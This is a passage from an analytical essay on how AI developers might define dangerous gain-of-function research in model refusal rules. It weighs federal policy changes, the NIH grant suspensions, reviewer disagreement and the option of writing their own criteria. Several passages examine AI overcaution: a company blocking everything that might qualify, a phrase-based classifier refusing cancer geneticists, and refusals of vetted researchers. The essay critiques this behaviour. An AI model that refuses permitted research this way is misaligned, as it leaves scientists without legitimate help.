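| Mirror organism | Probably answer | Answer | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse |
| Drug-resistant tuberculosis | Probably answer | Answer | Probably refuse | Refuse, or treat as potential DGOF | Refuse |

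On 1 May 2025, a company rule tied to "current policy" would still have referred to the older policies, because the 2024 policy would not take effect for another five days. A company that assumed "current policy" meant the newest published document would have applied the wrong list.

The column for 1 June 2025 is based on the order having become current policy, which was open to dispute. The order's wording is also awkward. It first defines DGOF as research that enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or spread, then lists the seven outcomes. A drug-resistant strain may be no more infectious or harmful than an ordinary one, so on a strict reading, making one doesn't count. But re-creating an extinct virus doesn't enhance anything either, and it is on the list, so the opening was probably meant loosely. Mirror organisms are harder to place, because the order doesn't mention them and making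 one wouldn't enhance an existing agent.

Under the moving reference, the rule on mirror organisms was clear by 1 August 2026, four days after the government published the policy. Under the fixed reference, the model probably could still have helped. For tuberculosis, the company still had to make a decision under the moving reference, because federal policy sends potential DGOF to a review body and a chatbot has no equivalent.

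The answers under the company's own wording stayed the same throughout. Part of that advantage comes from timing, because a company writing its rule in mid-2024 might not have thought of mirror organisms. The actual company's clause on drug resistance may also be too broad. Scientists developing a new tuberculosis drug need to know how easily the bacteria become resistant to it, so the company would have to write an exception for them or send them to trusted access.

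### What a change costs

Outdated citations are the most visible problem and usually the easiest to fix. HRI could correct one line on a form, but an AI developer may have repeated a definition in its usage terms, safety framework, help pages and customer contracts, and a user who finds two versions will reasonably ask which one the model follows. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. If a framework adopts whatever definition the government currently uses, it is unclear whether a federal change to that definition counts as a change to the framework.

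Retraining the classifier takes more work. Adding an agent to a list affects only the training examples about that agent, but moving from a list to a test of consequences affects nearly all of them. Suppose staff had marked 12,000 examples as allowed because the organism wasn't listed. Reconsidering them at three minutes each would take specialists 600 hours, before anyone trained or tested the new classifier. Anthropic expected refining its classifier for Fable 5 to take weeks or months, even though no federal definition had changed.

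If a company's rule follows whatever federal policy is current, its users may get no warning when a definition changes. Read literally, such a rule changed when the White House science office approved the 2026 policy, eight days before the public could read it. Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy and 180 days to set up their committees for the 2026 one. A company could give its users similar notice by announcing when it will start to apply a new federal definition, but its rule would then refer to a fixed version of the policy until the company updated it.

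A moving reference also ties the rule to elections. The 2025 order came less than four months after a change of president, and the White House began it by criticising "the Biden Administration" for "insufficient levels of oversight". A company that cites the order when it refuses a question sends the user to that partisan complaint. No statute prevents the next president from replacing the definition again. The *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives, would make the definition more durable by giving the order the force of law. But it would enact the order's narrower definition, and the 2026 policy would still contain the wider one.

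Party politics doesn't fully explain the changes. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the security nonprofit NTI placed the order in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition" of work against biological threats but warned that it endangered crucial research. The seven outcomes date from the Obama administration. A company that had based its wording on the outcomes in 2012 and left out the list of agents would have needed fairly few changes since.

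### Whether changes correct mistakes

The best reason to prefer a moving reference is that governments sometimes correct mistakes in their definitions. A company with a fixed reference keeps those mistakes, and a company with its own wording has to find them without help. For example, the 2026 policy covers mirror organisms, a danger that earlier officials had no reason to consider. Ending the list also extended coverage to dangerous organisms that nobody had added to it.

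Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the 2024 policy in October of that year with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. The participants supported the policy's aims but found its key terms unclear, and some worried that two institutions would read the same rule differently. One said that the people responsible for applying the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". A company that had copied those terms into a content rule would have made its own rule unclear too, and should have welcomed a revision.

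The revision fixed only part of this. The United States Government describes the 2026 policy as a "single, clear standard" replacing several "complex and subjective" ones, and having one policy is simpler than having several. But the participants had asked for more precise definitions and practical examples. The condition about consequences for society still has no threshold, and the guidance that might supply examples hasn't appeared.

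A revision can also remove something the company needed. The 2024 advice on overseeing computational models was the part of the policy closest to an AI developer's own problem. Its removal is a minor change for a virology department, but a company whose rules automatically followed the current policy would have lost that advice too.

A company can get most of the benefit of revisions without accepting them automatically. It could keep its own wording and have a named employee compare it with each new federal definition within, say, 30 days. It would then publish what it adopted or rejected and why. In August 2026, it could have added mirror organisms, if it hadn't already, and kept the 2024 advice on computational models. This takes more work than a moving reference, and a company that skips the comparison for a few years will have a rule as outdated as any fixed reference.

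## Does a company inherit the disputes over the definitions it cites?

A company that cites the federal definition of DGOF inherits most of the dispute over what the definition covers, because it has to apply the same words. It also inherits part of the dispute over whether such research is worth the risk, but it can avoid much of the political dispute if it is careful about what it cites and how.

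### Reactions to the 2026 policy

The administration argues that one clear standard is better than several weak ones. HHS calls the July 2026 policy a unified, risk-based approach, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, promised "clear, enforceable safeguards". Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, says that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer grade their own homework. That is a reasonable argument for outside review, since an agency that wants to fund a project has a motive to find it safe.

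The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), who writes weekly essays for the group Biosafety Now, welcomed the policy. He traces most of the seven outcomes to the Fink Report of 2004, so he doesn't accept that the government has invented unreasonably broad categories. He also approves of the separate treatment of potential DGOF, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might try. And he likes that the scientist leading the project makes the first judgment, because that scientist understands the experiment better than any official.

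The critics include people who want tighter rules. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control of risky pathogen research, told *Science* that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) excerpts the English original. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying she thought officials meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Huxiu's fuller text also includes her more practical objection that scientists often can't predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it.

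Wain-Hobson answered that NIH has no reason to discourage the research it exists to fund. That is a fair reply about motives, but a rule can have that effect without anyone intending it. A university that risks losing federal life-sciences money for five years may tell a scientist to drop a harmless project because arguing about it isn't worth the trouble.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but wants the policy clarified. It objects that the definitions are broad, the line between DGOF and potential DGOF is ambiguous, and the penalties are high for rules this unclear. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards. Within the US, he would rather the government invested in safe facilities and training than risk banning useful research.

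### The suspended projects

The best evidence of how the definition works in practice comes from grants that NIH suspended in 2025 under the executive order, whose wording the 2026 policy largely follows.

In July 2025, Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted more than 40 paused awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, flagged another 172 for possible suspension in a letter. A year later, *Science* reported that 40 awards had been paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that NIH had paused at least several more since. There is no sign that these later pauses included most of the 172.

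The US government tied the end of the suspension to the missing agency guidance, so many of these scientists had probably been waiting about seventeen months by early December 2026.

Tuberculosis is a surprising disease to find at the top of such a list. It killed 1.3 million people in a year, according to Treatment Action Group, but antibiotics can treat it and it spreads slowly, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden dangerous outbreak. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium. NIH had flagged twelve of the studies under the order's clause on resistance to treatment. That may be because testing whether a gene causes resistance can produce a resistant strain in the laboratory, even when the purpose is a better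 drug.

The antibody projects are harder to explain, because they studied the immune system's defences against deadly viruses and didn't work directly with pathogens. The 2026 policy counts a component of a microorganism as a "biological agent", but on a natural reading only if the component can itself cause harm. On that reading, a study of antibodies and a harmless viral fragment would fall outside the definition. Perhaps somebody at NIH worried that such a study would reveal which mutations let a virus escape the antibodies.

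NIH's staff and its leadership disagreed about the list. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the director's office had asked its infectious-disease institute for every project that could potentially meet the definition. It said staff then "inappropriately" decided which ones really did and shortened the list, so Memoli told them to submit all of it for a temporary pause, with a final decision on each project to come later.

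Both accounts can be true. The experts were judging which projects met the definition, and the leadership wanted every project that might meet it. The suspensions are weak evidence that the definition covers tuberculosis research, because nobody has made the final decisions. They are better evidence of what happens when officials apply an unclear definition cautiously and take a long time to settle the doubtful cases. An AI company has the same temptation to block everything that might qualify, because that is much easier than deciding what does.

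### Disputes over wording

The company inherits almost all of this dispute, and in some ways the problem gets worse. The policy uses "substantial risk" to mark DGOF and "could potentially" to mark potential DGOF. A virologist who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a mutation will make her virus spread more easily can't tell from those phrases which category her work falls into. Elsewhere the policy defines "has the potential" to mean that experts would expect an outcome with non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. That presumably sets a lower limit for potential DGOF, but it doesn't show where DGOF begins. A university can leave that question to the federal review body, but a company has to settle it alone.

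Experienced reviewers also disagree. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, summarises a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues. For the review, three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years' experience, judged 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine described DGOF and six didn't, and split on the other seven. The blogger discloses having worked with several of the review's authors.

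*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) found wider disagreement under the older DURC definition. Eighteen experienced reviewers assessed up to four student projects each in 2021, using questions adapted from the government's guide. For two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%.

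The researchers chose projects they expected reviewers to disagree about, so the study probably overstates disagreement about ordinary work. All four projects fell outside the lists of agents and outcomes that triggered mandatory review, so the result is more relevant now that reviewers can no longer exclude a project because its organism isn't on a list.

Committees reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. Suppose 70% of qualified reviewers would call a certain experiment DGOF, and two institutions each have five randomly chosen reviewers vote on it. Each committee has about an 84% chance of a majority for DGOF. The chance that the two committees reach opposite decisions is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%. Two AI companies that cited the same definition and hired equally good reviewers could therefore end up with different rules for the same experiment.

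### Disputes over risk and benefit

W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026 that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could cause pandemics. In a reply, Wain-Hobson (2026) accused them of confusing gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind. He asked for one example in which the dangerous kind had helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine, and said its benefit to the public was zero. Hospital infection-control specialists are divided too. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) quotes Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, as saying that ending the funding completely "undermines our primary defense".

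Part of this disagreement is about what DGOF means, and people who seem to disagree about the value of the research may be thinking of different experiments. Wain-Hobson's challenge is hard to meet if DGOF means making bird flu spread between mammals, but much easier if it also includes finding out how tuberculosis becomes resistant to antibiotics, because that knowledge can help scientists design new drugs.

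The definition contains part of this dispute. A footnote states that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, and that this possible benefit should be weighed against the possible harm to society. So whether an experiment counts as DGOF may depend partly on how useful it is. A company that copies the footnote has to estimate the value of a stranger's research from a conversation. If it leaves the footnote out, its rule is stricter than the government's, and it would have to explain why.

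But the company's decision also differs from a funder's. An experiment usually stops when NIH suspends its grant, but a scientist with colleagues and a laboratory can often carry on if a chatbot declines to help plan it, so a refusal normally disrupts research less. The risk also differs, because someone using a public chatbot may have no biosafety committee overseeing their work. A company can reasonably take no position on whether anyone should do this research and still not want a public model to help plan it. Gronvall and Wain-Hobson might both accept that position.

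The position is less convincing in a trusted access programme, where the company has vetted the users. If it still refuses to help them with lawful, privately funded DGOF research, it is in effect agreeing with the people who think that research shouldn't happen, and it ought to defend that view openly.

### Politics and the origin of COVID-19

The argument about gain-of-function research is also an argument about where COVID-19 came from. Some people think scientists may have engineered the virus, and others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Wain-Hobson wrote that scientists have not settled the question but "it doesn't look good". Treatment Action Group blames "bad faith conspiracy theorizing" about the pandemic's origins for muddying the definition of gain-of-function research.

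Citing the Biden administration's 2024 policy wouldn't avoid this history. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the pandemic had also spurred those rules, as had concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan.

However, Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus and found it much clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gronvall was positive too, though she said its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Lipsitch then gave the May 2025 order cautious support, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he worked at the time. His record suggests that his complaint about the 2026 wording isn't partisan. Gronvall's criticism is more openly political. She told *Science* that the Trump administration treats scientists, instead of disease, as the enemy.

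Nobody seems to have tested whether users think a company that cites the policy has taken a side. The seven outcomes shouldn't give that impression, since officials wrote them years before the pandemic and they don't depend on any theory of how it began. The label "dangerous gain-of-function research" is more provocative. ASM complained that the policy treats as "dangerous" some research that scientists had carried out under strict safety rules. A microbiologist whose request is refused under that label may well feel accused. Naming the outcome instead, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, gives her less reason to think about Wuhan.

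### Objective criteria

Better criteria would help most with the dispute over wording. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) recommends that federal agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined criteria for DGOF. The criteria are meant to help both experts and AI systems review research. If agencies adopted them, a company could apply them too and show a user which criterion her request met.

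The review by Godbold and colleagues, some of whom work at the RAND centre that produced the framework, shows what such criteria could look like. They propose combining the seven outcomes with a catalogue of genetic sequences sorted by function, so that a reviewer asks what a gene does to its host. Searching for the phrase "gain of function" works badly. Of 20,099 papers that used the term in the title or abstract, more than 73% concerned human mutations in cancer and other conditions, with no microbe involved. Only 15 described experiments that met the federal criteria. The researchers also found 62 papers in which scientists had moved a worrying sequence into a different microbe and given it a new ability to cause disease, and only 12 of those used the term. A classifier that looked for the phrase would therefore interrupt cancer geneticists and miss most of the work it was meant to catch.

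RAND's proposal is a working paper that may not have had formal peer review, and no agency appears to have adopted it. A larger problem is that objective criteria can describe what an experiment does to a microbe, but they can't determine how much harm is too much. If 10,000 extra hospital admissions counted as a serious consequence for society, every reviewer could apply that number, but officials would still have to choose and defend it.

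The same problem affects AI reviewers. A developer that wanted to train one on the 22 virus papers would have answers that experts agreed on for 15 of them. For the other seven, it would have to pick one expert's opinion or train the system to report that experts disagree. Reporting the disagreement is more honest, but the company would then need a rule for handling such cases.

### A company's own analysis

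A company could instead publish its own risk analysis. For each kind of request, it would set out what harm could follow, how much the model adds to what the user could find elsewhere, and what legitimate users lose if the model refuses. This would fit a chatbot much better than a funding rule does.

Outsiders would find a company's own definition hard to trust if it rested on unpublished tests, as the anonymous biologist's complaint about Claude Fable 5 showed. The definition would also depend heavily on which experts the company chose. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project in the *Mapping variation* study, and a company that asked only three of them about the most disputed projects could have received almost any answer.

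Publishing how the reviewers voted would help. If the company disclosed that four of seven reviewers wanted to block a type of request, users would know that the case was close and could argue with the reasons on each side. Its lawyers might object, because the three dissenting opinions would look bad after an accident. But reporting only the majority view would overstate how certain the company's experts are.

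### Several sources, or an independent body

Citing several sources would make it harder to read the rule as support for one administration. A company might take its list of risky experiments from the Fink Report and add mirror organisms from the 2026 policy. It could use the World Health Organization's guidance framework for the life sciences to explain its approach to users outside the United States. It would then say where it departs from each source and why. This is more work than naming one policy, and readers may suspect that the company picked the passages that suited it.

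Citing several sources may also suggest more agreement than there is. The Fink Report and two federal policies that descend from it are not three separate opinions. WHO's framework is more independent, but WHO wrote it to help governments and others govern dual-use research, so a company would have to work out what it implies for a chatbot's answers.

An independent body could do that work for everyone. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) called for a "fully independent" system to govern the safety and security of American life-sciences research. A similar body for AI could maintain a definition, publish decisions on difficult cases, and revise the definition in response to new science rather than a change of president. Companies could still choose whether to follow the definition, but they would have the body's decisions to help them interpret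 it.

No such standards body exists for AI, and a new one would face disputes of its own. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in *Infection Control Today* what gap the new federal review board fills and "who chooses who sits at the table". People would ask the same questions about an AI body. If AI companies paid for it, critics would doubt its independence, and if the government paid, a later administration could cut its budget. Its members would also have to decide whether Lipkin and Fischhoff or Wain-Hobson had the better argument about benefits.

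### Whether a company's own wording is safer

Every definition in this field has critics, and a company that writes its own would probably avoid few of the disputes over wording. A private rule against "making a disease agent resistant to the drugs that treat it" could catch many of the tuberculosis studies that NIH suspended, and the same scientists would object for the same reasons. Much of the difficulty comes from the biology, and rewording the rule can't remove it, because one experiment can both explain how a bacterium survives a drug and produce a bacterium that survives it.

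Writing its own definition does free a company from other people's interpretations. A scientist whose tuberculosis grant is suspended might ask a model to help her analyse data she collected before the suspension. If the company has announced that it follows the federal definition, people will ask whether it also follows NIH's reading of it. If the model refused, the company would seem to be enforcing a pause that NIH itself calls temporary. The company could reply that it follows the text and judges cases itself, but it would have to repeat this each time an agency published a decision. With its own rule, it would only need to point out that analysing old data doesn't create a resistant strain.

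A company that writes its own rule can correct it within days if tuberculosis researchers show that the rule blocks work it shouldn't. But if Treatment Action Group asks why the company's model refuses to discuss drug resistance, the company can't share the blame with the US government and will need a reason that makes sense to people who treat tuberculosis.
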